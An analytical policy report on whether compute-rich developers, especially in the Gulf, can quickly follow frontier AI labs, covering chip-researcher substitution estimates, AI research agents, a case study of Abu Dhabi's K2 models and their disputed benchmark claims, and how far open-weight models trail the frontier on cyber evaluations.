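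Abundant compute can help train junior researchers. Under ideal conditions, a twentieth of the 35,000 chips that G42 or Humain may buy could repeat Falcon-40B's training in a week. A developer that reserved that share could let junior teams lead about fifty such runs a year, choosing the data and diagnosing failures themselves. Few universities could afford to teach this way. The teams would still need experienced people to explain what had gone wrong, and some problems appear only in much larger runs.

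### How far chips can replace researchers

Suppose that a follower has as much compute as the leader but a tenth of the researchers. How much research it can do depends on how well chips can stand in for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, extra chips are useless without people to use them, and the higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. A standard formula combines compute K and researchers L:

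output = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Setting K and L to 1 for the leader gives an output of 1. The follower has K = 1 and L = 0.1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the follower's output is

[0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10]^(−1) = 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18

or 18% of the leader's. At σ = 1, where the formula reduces to the square root of K × L, the follower reaches 32%, and at σ = 2 it reaches 43%. These numbers are only an illustration, because the equal weights are arbitrary. They also describe the pace of original research, and a follower can reuse much of what the leader has already found.

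In the same formula, σ determines whether extra compute can make up for the missing researchers. To match the leader's output, the follower would need 2.8 times the leader's compute at σ = 2 and ten times at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, the follower could never exceed 20% of the leader's output, however much compute it had.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. If a company minimises its costs, then

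ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the price of a researcher and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that decade, so σ shows up in how strongly the companies shifted their spending towards chips. The estimate was 2.58, which means that chips replace people easily.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than salaries. The new estimate was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that chips and people are almost useless without each other.

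The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption is hard to reconcile with an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), taken from You (2025), that OpenAI's final training runs used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the second estimate.

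Other authors have relied on judgement or on evidence from other industries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes σ is 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts ρ between −1.2 and −0.15 in other parts of the economy, which is a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. The author, who calls the piece a rough research note, thinks σ is higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that companies find new ways to work when one input becomes plentiful, so long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones. The author also warns that most measurements come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A tenfold shortage of researchers is well outside that range.

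The table applies the formula to these values.

| σ | Source | Follower's output with equal compute | Compute needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments | 10% | No amount is enough |
| 0.83 | Forethought, lower guess | 28% | 81 times the leader's |
| 1 | Forethought, upper guess | 32% | 10 times |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting all research compute | 46% | 2.5 times |

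On these estimates, the follower does between a tenth and a half of the leader's research, and the extra compute it would need ranges from manageable to impossible. Cunningham and colleagues call the published evidence inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A Gulf developer could ask its own project leaders this before ordering more chips.

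Headcounts probably understate the shortage, because the formula counts all researchers equally. Tadepalli objects that this kind of model implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best rather than its average. Their median answer was six times. The survey was small and the answers were guesses, but they suggest that a few excellent hires could be worth more than many ordinary ones.

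### What agents can already do

AI agents might supply the missing labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* estimates how much by dividing the tokens that a developer can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model writes while doing one day of a researcher's work. By that method, 35,000 chips running a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 at a twentieth of their peak speed would do four million researcher-days of work every day. The 500,000 figure could be ten times too high or too low, and the total leaves out the compute that agents use to read. The estimate also assumes that the model works as well as an expert, so the agents' quality matters far more than how many a Gulf developer could run.

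The leading companies say AI agents are quickly getting better at research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Anthropic said the same month that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

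Tadepalli writes that Anthropic measures automation by dividing its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI has automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

Cunningham and colleagues collected other measures. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview. Its engineers also added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret, but the upward trend is clear.

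TasteVal comes closer to testing the skill that compute-rich developers lack. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data, and gave each participant up to 40 hours of use of one H100 chip. Participants decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate Claude model wrote all the code so that programming skill made no difference. Twenty-four human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, did the same tasks, and the best attempt at each became the baseline.

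The main score is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and the model needs 10 to match it, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the main change is that models reach a good answer sooner.

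Extra thinking may also help, which would suit a developer with spare chips. An older model, Claude Opus 5.0, reached the same results with less experimental compute when the test made it think longer between experiments. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high and its total cost was 53% higher, but the interval was wide enough to include no improvement.

### Where agents still need direction

The TasteVal tasks came with a chosen problem and a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without either. The team gave agents the central research questions of two good unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the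 agents' papers. Two cases are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approach, but they were also well placed to judge the answers.

TasteVal also provides weak evidence of the same weakness. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the test data that the models normally used to check their progress in four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts never tried this harder version. Still, the result is consistent with the rejected papers, and developers working on a new model seldom have a clear score to optimize.

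Agents also seem better at some of the three jobs that make senior researchers valuable than at others. They are now good at choosing small experiments when someone has set the goal, but weaker at diagnosing failures. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people are given 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Agents' ability to judge which methods will still work at full scale is largely untested, since every TasteVal experiment ran on one chip.

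The agents' lack of originality may matter less. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions and found none that used a newly invented method. Most combined or tuned published ones. None of the human experts' submissions used an invented method either. A follower mainly needs to apply known methods well, so an agent that combines published ideas sensibly is already useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. A developer with few researchers could give agents the easily checked work and keep its people for model design.

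Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of how much that would achieve. It divides research into tasks that agents can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited agents, research output cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of researchers and α is the share of tasks that agents can do. Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another, so it is a different quantity from Whitfill and Wu's. Tadepalli uses 0.61 and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

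At σ = 0.61, agents that could do a quarter of the tasks would at most double a team's output. A team a tenth of the leader's size would need agents that could do 59% of the tasks to match a leader that used no agents. Depending on σ, that share could be as low as 32% or as high as 90%. But the leader has agents too. If both teams' agents can do the same share of tasks, the limit on output rises by the same proportion for each team, and the leader can still do ten times as much.

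### Who has the best agents

The leader's agents may well be better, because companies often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them, if they release them at all. Epoch AI wrote in April that frontier companies can run more of the best agents to speed up their own research. It called the gains at the time perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. Still, it thought they could widen these companies' lead within a few years even if the compute gap stayed the same.

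A Gulf developer that did not want to depend on a provider's agents could run an open-weight model on its own chips, though it would lag behind the best closed model. If open models trail by four to six months in research skill, as they do in general capability, and the multiplier keeps doubling every three months, their multiplier would be 2.5 to 4 times lower, at about 0.6 to 0.9. That would be somewhat below the human experts on the same tasks, but still useful to a developer that has few such experts, especially at a thirtieth of the price.

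Hiring and agents work better together than either does alone. In Tadepalli's formula, the limit on research output is proportional to the number of people, so doubling the number of senior researchers doubles that limit, however much the agents can do. With agents, each senior researcher can also direct far more work than before, as long as they have time left after the duties a developer cannot hand over, including safety testing. A developer with 35,000 chips and cheap agents would probably gain more from ten more senior researchers than from another thousand chips.

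## A worked case: Abu Dhabi's K2 models, 2025–2026

In about 16 months, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has built on an open-weight model, trained on other models' outputs and hired researchers abroad. It is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Its K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 series.

The university set up the institute in May 2025, with staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris (MBZUAI, 2026). They could build on two models the university had already released, the general model K2-65B, from 2024, and the Arabic model Jais (MBZUAI, 2025). The institute publishes more detail about its training than most developers do, so outsiders can check much of what it borrowed and what it made itself.

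### K2 Think's recipe

The institute and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 9 September 2025. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They chose that model because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any gain would come from their own recipe, and because its size allowed quick experiments. They also wanted practice they could later apply to the institute's own base models.

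K2 Think's developers began with supervised fine-tuning on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of reasoning traces and answers covering mathematics, code, science and general chat. K2 Think therefore combined another developer's base model with distillation. The fine-tuned model scored 79.3% on AIME 2024 and 72.1% on AIME 2025. Most of the gain came in the first third of training.

The team then applied reinforcement learning, using about 92,000 questions from the Guru dataset whose answers a program can check. They covered mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. This stage improved the AIME 2024 score by only about 5%. The same training on the Qwen base model without fine-tuning raised the score by nearly 40%, but it still finished well below the fine-tuned model's. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments with much smaller models, reinforcement learning alone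 nearly always beat distillation alone. The opposite result here may be due to the larger model, the better traces or the modest number of questions.

Cheng and colleagues also report what failed. Gains from reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model levelled off early, and the training sometimes made the model worse. They suspect that heavy fine-tuning had left it less able to try other ways of reasoning. They tried to save compute by limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and 32,000 later, but the model ended up worse than before the reinforcement learning. More than 30 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) made almost no difference.

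The last part of the recipe involves no training. When a user asks a question, the system works as follows:

1. Another language model, which the institute did not train for the purpose, writes a short plan without solving the problem.
2. K2 Think reads the question and the plan and writes three answers.
3. An outside model compares the answers in pairs and discards the worse one each time until one is left.

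Cheng and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on four mathematics tests. These included HMMT, a university-run tournament for school pupils, and Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of 173 olympiad problems.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 86.3% | 77.7% | 66.5% | 56.7% |
| With a plan | 85.2% | 81.0% | 71.9% | 59.0% |
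| With the best of three answers | 90.8% | 81.2% | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| With both | 90.8% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 60.7% |

### The claim to match much larger models

In its announcement, MBZUAI said that K2 Think outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times larger and led all open-source models on these four tests. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab soon published a critique arguing that MBZUAI had overstated the results by making unfair comparisons and using test questions that had also appeared in the training data.

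The institute's own figures support the complaint about comparisons. Its headline score pools all 263 questions, and two-thirds of them come from Omni-MATH-Hard, K2 Think's strongest test relative to its rivals. K2 Think led the open models only on that test. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on AIME 2024, and three open models beat it on AIME 2025. The headline score also compares K2 Think's best of three answers with single answers from the other models. The table recalculates the averages from Cheng and colleagues' published scores.

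| Model | All questions pooled | Four tests weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| K2 Think, trained model alone | 63.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B (Nvidia) | 65.8% | 74.0% |

K2 Think leads the table on the pooled average only when it uses the outside model, and even then it trails GPT-OSS and DeepSeek when each test counts equally. Without the outside model, it trails every rival in the table, including Nvidia's model of the same size, on both averages.

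Comparing the models by size is also misleading. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as K2 Think, but if it activates 37 billion for each token, as DeepSeek's R1 does, the two models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 averaged about 15,000 tokens per answer, while K2 Think averaged about 24,000 and had to write three answers to each question. K2 Think therefore needed roughly four times as much arithmetic per question, before counting the outside model's work. Its real advantage is that it needs much less memory.

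Cheng and colleagues mistakenly say that K2 Think beat GPT-OSS 20B on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They give GPT-OSS 20B's score as 42.2%, but their results table lists that score for a Qwen model. GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.2%, higher than K2 Think's 64.0%.

MBZUAI came closest to answering the critics of its training data in January 2026, when *K2 Think V2* reported that the institute had improved the Guru dataset for the next model, partly by removing overlaps with important tests. MBZUAI did not present this as a response to the critics, but it implies that the earlier dataset contained such overlaps. K2 Think may therefore have been trained on some of the questions it was later tested on, and nobody can work out from the published scores how much that helped.

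The recipe still produced a reasoning model that was competitive with others of its size, from a base that Alibaba had not tuned for reasoning. But K2 Think was weaker than the strongest open models of 2025, and the gap was wider outside mathematics. It scored 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 19% for GPT-OSS 120B.

### K2-V2: the institute's own base model

In December 2025 the institute released K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *K2-V2*, explain how they trained it from scratch, starting with 12.25 trillion tokens of pre-training. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that took

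6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 1.225×10¹³ ≈ 5.1×10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand H100 chips could do the pre-training in about 15 days at 40% of their peak speed, or 24 days at 25%. The pre-training used about a hundredth of the compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The institute then put the model through four stages of mid-training on another 2.7 trillion tokens, which brought the total to about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

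The institute seems to have used far fewer than 10,000 chips. Each training step processed 1,200 text sequences, three on each group of eight chips, so the run needed 400 groups, or 3,200 chips. These were Nvidia H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but more memory. At 25 to 40% of peak speed, pre-training would have taken seven to eleven weeks. The 35,000 chips that G42 may buy could do the same work in about a week.

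Liu and colleagues could copy some decisions from others. For example, they chose the learning rate after looking at Meta's Llama 3 and checking the value in their own small tests. Other decisions required people who could interpret the model's behavior during training. The team tested three ways of lowering the learning rate on a model with only 257 million parameters. The differences were negligible, and they chose to lower the rate gradually to zero. Near the end of the real run, they noticed that the model had almost stopped changing once the rate fell below a hundredth of its peak, so they set a minimum rate and kept training. They could not have found this problem in a small test because it appeared only at full size.

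They also automated part of a senior researcher's judgement. A model's loss sometimes jumps during training. Most jumps soon correct themselves, but a lasting one can damage the model. If the lowest loss in a window of recent steps is above one limit and the highest is above another, the monitoring program returns to the last saved checkpoint, restarts the run and alerts the engineers. Most jumps came in the first 40% of training. Another developer could copy this system, though it would have to find suitable limits for its own run.

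K2-V2 shows that the institute can complete a large pre-training run, but not that it gets as much from its compute as the best Chinese laboratories do. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released a month later, used an estimated 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than K2-V2. LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct*, K2-V2's official description, reports a score of 69.3% at the highest reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test GPQA. Thinking Machines published a score of 87.9% for Kimi K2.5. Part of that gap comes from reinforcement learning, which K2-V2 had not yet undergone. The models also have different designs, and different companies tested them, so the gap does not reflect skill alone.

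### Data that other companies' models wrote

K2-V2's parameters began as random numbers, so no other company's weights went into it. But its pre-training data includes a set of about 950 billion words that the institute lists as questions and answers written by Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral. That figure seems to include a lot of human writing, because the institute added the questions and answers to the end of existing web pages and trained on both together. The web pages contain about 695 billion words, which leaves roughly 255 billion written by Mistral-7B. The whole set made up 16% of K2-V2's pre-training data, so the part written by Mistral-7B was about 4%.

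Mistral's model also contributed little knowledge of its own at this stage. It wrote question-answer pairs about a page that K2-V2 had just processed, and took the answers from that page. A second model checked 8,000 of the documents and found that the source pages supported more than 95% of the pairs.

Other models contributed much more to the way K2-V2 reasons. For mid-training, the institute gathered over 250 million mathematics problems and had two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write the solutions. It added an Nvidia dataset that contains solutions by DeepSeek's R1. Qwen models also wrote examples of more than 100 styles of reasoning, such as giving a quick intuitive answer and then checking it slowly. The table shows K2-V2's scores before and after mid-training, next to those of Alibaba's base model of similar size.

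| Test | K2-V2 after pre-training | K2-V2 after mid-training | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.3% | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| MMLU in Arabic | 65.4% | 65.5% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 55.1% | 34.9% |
| MATH | 27.8% | 91.4% | 58.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 46.9% | 1.7% |

K2-V2 improved greatly at mathematics, but its general knowledge hardly changed. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 showed a similar pattern, retaining far more of R1's ability in mathematics than in science. Some of K2-V2's scores jumped at the start of a stage and then stayed flat, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a change in how the model writes its answers rather than to new knowledge. Mid-training also included natural text, so the gains cannot all be due to the other models' outputs.

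The last stage, supervised fine-tuning, used about 10 million examples. GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the answers, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its reasoning sometimes included phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT", which the team searched for and removed. The team also dropped mathematics questions that commercial models had generated, to make sure it was allowed to train on the data.

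### What "sovereign" covers

On 27 January 2026, the institute released K2 Think V2, which it described as its first "fully sovereign" reasoning model. The institute replaced the Qwen base with K2-V2 and added two rounds of reinforcement learning on the improved Guru dataset. The first K2 Think would have failed South Korea's test for a domestic model because another company had done the pre-training. K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 would probably pass, since the test concerns weights.

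"Sovereign" is a fair word in the sense of control, which is how the Qatari team used it, because the institute has the weights, the data and the training code. But the evidence suggests the word is wrong if it means that the UAE could have produced the same model without foreign ones. K2 Think V2 reasons at the highest of K2-V2's three effort levels, which the institute taught mostly with GPT-OSS's answers.

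K2-V2 scored almost nine points below Qwen2.5-72B on the Arabic test, even though the institute built the model's vocabulary to suit English and Arabic and included 203 billion words of Arabic text. That text was only about 2% of the pre-training mix. A government that mainly wants a good Arabic model may do better by adapting a foreign one, as Qatar did with Gemma. Training from scratch makes more sense if the aim is to build a team that can do it.

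The clearest independent score for the series is low. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* puts the model at 11 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, above the median of 8 for comparable models but far below Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 in November, and South Korea's Motif 3, which had scored 47. Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so the scores may not be strictly comparable, but a revision is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

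### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026, the institute launched K2 Horizon, a group of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The smallest can run on a watch. For the largest, the institute moved to a mixture of experts, the design that the leading Chinese laboratories already used. This model activates 23 billion parameters for each token, fewer than a third of K2-V2's 70 billion, so the compute that trained K2-V2 on 15 trillion tokens could train such a model on about 46 trillion.

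The institute compared the largest model with four open-weight models and three closed ones on 18 measures. The table gives some of the results from the model's official page, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*.

| Test | K2 Horizon | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 65.3% | 45.5% | 59.9% | 67.5% | 71.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 77.9% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
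| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7% | 46.1% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0% | 31.9% | 41.1% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 21.0% | 16.9% |

IFM describes K2 Horizon as matching or beating open models up to 2.6 times its size on tasks that involve tools and long workflows. This is mostly true for Inkling, the model 2.6 times its size, which K2 Horizon beat on 13 of the 18 measures. K2 Horizon also did better than Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on nearly every measure. But it beat GLM-5.2, which is twice its size, on only three of the 17 measures for which both have scores. GLM-5.2's lead is widest in physics. Lambert named CritPt, a physics benchmark, as an area where a stronger teacher should help a great deal, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, already matches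 GPT-5.6 Luna there.

The choice of comparison models makes K2 Horizon look closer to the frontier than it is. The closed models are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's stronger Opus and Fable models, as well as the open model Kimi K3. K2 Horizon scores within two points of GPT-5.6 Luna on Toolathlon, but this doesn't show that it is within two points of the best model available.

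The scores also depend on who ran the test. The institute took its rivals' results from Artificial Analysis where it could and otherwise ran the tests itself. It gives Inkling 55.1% and GLM-5.2 77.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Thinking Machines published 63.8% and 82.7%. These differences of five to nine points are as large as many of the gaps in the table. K2 Horizon's 15-point lead over Inkling on this test would shrink to about six points if Thinking Machines' figure for its own model were right. Artificial Analysis now recommends K2 Horizon in place of K2 Think V2. Scores from a single outside tester are a better basis for comparison than the institute's mixture.

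MBZUAI called K2 Horizon the largest fully open model release in AI history, with weights, code, training data and methods for every model. According to the official page for the 375-billion-parameter model, however, the institute had released the final weights and would release the data, training code and intermediate versions later. A complete release would let outsiders check whether the training data contained test questions, which was one of the complaints about K2 Think.

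### What the institute stopped borrowing

In September 2025 the institute used Qwen, a foreign base model, to learn how to teach a model to reason, and by December it had its own base model to apply those lessons to. It had already trained K2-65B, so it used Qwen by choice. Other developers could work in the same order, practising the later stages of training on a downloaded model, where mistakes waste little compute, while a separate team prepares the pre-training run.

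The K2 developer continued to use other models' outputs. The records for K2-V2 list models from Mistral, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek, all of them open-weight. Improving the reasoning of the developer's next model in the same way would therefore depend on others releasing stronger open-weight models. The full data for K2 Horizon would show whether this has changed.

It also still depends on people outside the UAE. MBZUAI says the three offices draw talent from the world's leading AI centres. The K2-V2 paper lists Eric Xing, the university's president, and Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory, as its two contacts, so some of the know-how is probably in California. The institute does not publish how many people work in each city or how many have led a large training run, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the know-how is in Abu Dhabi.

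By a rough estimate, K2 Horizon was at least seven to nine months behind the frontier, which is outside the six-month limit for a near-frontier model. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and still beat K2 Horizon on most tests in September, so the institute was at least three months behind the best open-weight models on those tests. The estimate assumes that those models were themselves four to six months behind the frontier. The gap looks smaller for work with software tools. A lack of chips in the country is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pre-training run for K2-V2 needed about a tenth as many chips as G42 may buy.

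## Does fast following spread frontier-level capability?

Anyone can now download K2 Horizon. Whether releases like this spread frontier-level capability depends on what "spread" means. A capability can spread to more users, as when someone who could not write a working exploit last year can now get a model to write one. It can also spread to more producers, meaning organisations that can build such a model. In the strictest sense, it spreads only when more organisations can advance the frontier themselves.

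In that strictest sense, very little has spread. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four. Production has spread further. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, as a sign that more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. Use has spread furthest, because anyone with the hardware can run an openly released model.

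A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after others have shown it to be possible, by reusing what they made or learned. The argument that fast followers spread dangerous capabilities has four premises:

1. Open base models, and outputs that a developer can train on, stay within months of the frontier.
2. A developer with plenty of chips can add what the base lacks.
3. What it adds includes dangerous capability as well as benchmark skill.
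4. It releases or sells the result to people who would not otherwise have it.

If all four are true, dangerous capabilities reach more people, and sooner, than they would through the leading companies alone.

### How close the open bases stay

The best evidence for the first premise is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

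AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and itself below the cyber frontier. The headline lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model can stall from poor planning rather than poor hacking.

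AISI also warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This was about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. But the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, so K3 was much further behind on reliability.

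The frontier has moved again since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have comparable skills during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests a lag of four to six months. Adding that lag to Astra's September release gives January to March, though K3's record suggests a first success may come well before reliable ones.

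The general lag has also stayed within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis and finds the date when a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If the US government persuaded a Gulf developer to give up Chinese base models, the developer would start about three months further behind.

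The first premise is weaker for teacher outputs than for base models, because the leading companies withhold some of their strongest systems. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 and public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cyber and biology safeguards. A follower can still learn ordinary coding from Fable, but Fable's safeguards keep much of the hacking skill out of the follower's training data.

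The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the US has tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies have made distillation harder. This is a forecast, and Raschka's later measurement does not yet show a longer lag. If it is right, Gulf developers would also fall further behind, even with the same supply of chips, because their best base models come from these Chinese companies.

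### What extra training adds

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best recent test of how much further training can add to a strong base. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size that Moonshot built it on the same base as Kimi K3. Moonshot says the main change was much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2, and the error rate on a test designed to provoke invented claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Independent scores also improved. K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

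This supports the second premise for a laboratory like Moonshot. It is weaker evidence about developers with few senior researchers, because Moonshot also reworked its training system to get stable returns from extra compute, which is the kind of work those developers find hardest. Moonshot did not publish how much compute it used, so nobody can calculate how much a Gulf company would need to repeat the gain. K2 Horizon, the Gulf's own best example, is less encouraging because it trailed a three-month-old open-weight model on most tests.

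### When a follower gains ground

A follower has to improve its model faster than the frontier moves. Suppose that a developer downloads an open base that is four months behind the frontier and works on it for six months. If it adds g months' worth of frontier progress, then

lag at release = 4 + 6 − g

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly 1.2 points a month. The table assumes that open-model developers keep publishing new models and stay four months behind the frontier.

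| Progress added in six months | In index points | Lag at release | Compared with the newest open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 months | 3 months worse |
| 6 months | 7 | 4 months | the same |
| 8 months | 9.3 | 2 months | 2 months better |
| 10 months | 11.7 | none | 4 months better |

In the first row, the developer has improved its model but fallen further behind the frontier. Its customers would be better off downloading the newest open model, which cost the developer nothing. To narrow the gap, the developer has to add more than six months of progress in six months, however close to the frontier it starts. If the frontier sped up by half during the project, the developer would need to add more than nine months' worth of progress at the old pace.

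Shorter projects can help, because early gains often come fastest. K2 Think made most of its fine-tuning gains in the first third of the run. If a developer could add three months of progress in two months, its lag would fall from four months to three, and it could then start again from a newer base model.

A developer that starts each project from the newest open model begins four months behind every time, so its lag at release stays the same unless it learns to add more per project. A developer that keeps training its own model can build on earlier gains. If each six-month project added seven months of progress, it would close a four-month gap in four projects, or two years. If each added only five, its lag would grow by a month per project. In practice, its gains would probably shrink as it approached the frontier and ran out of things to copy.

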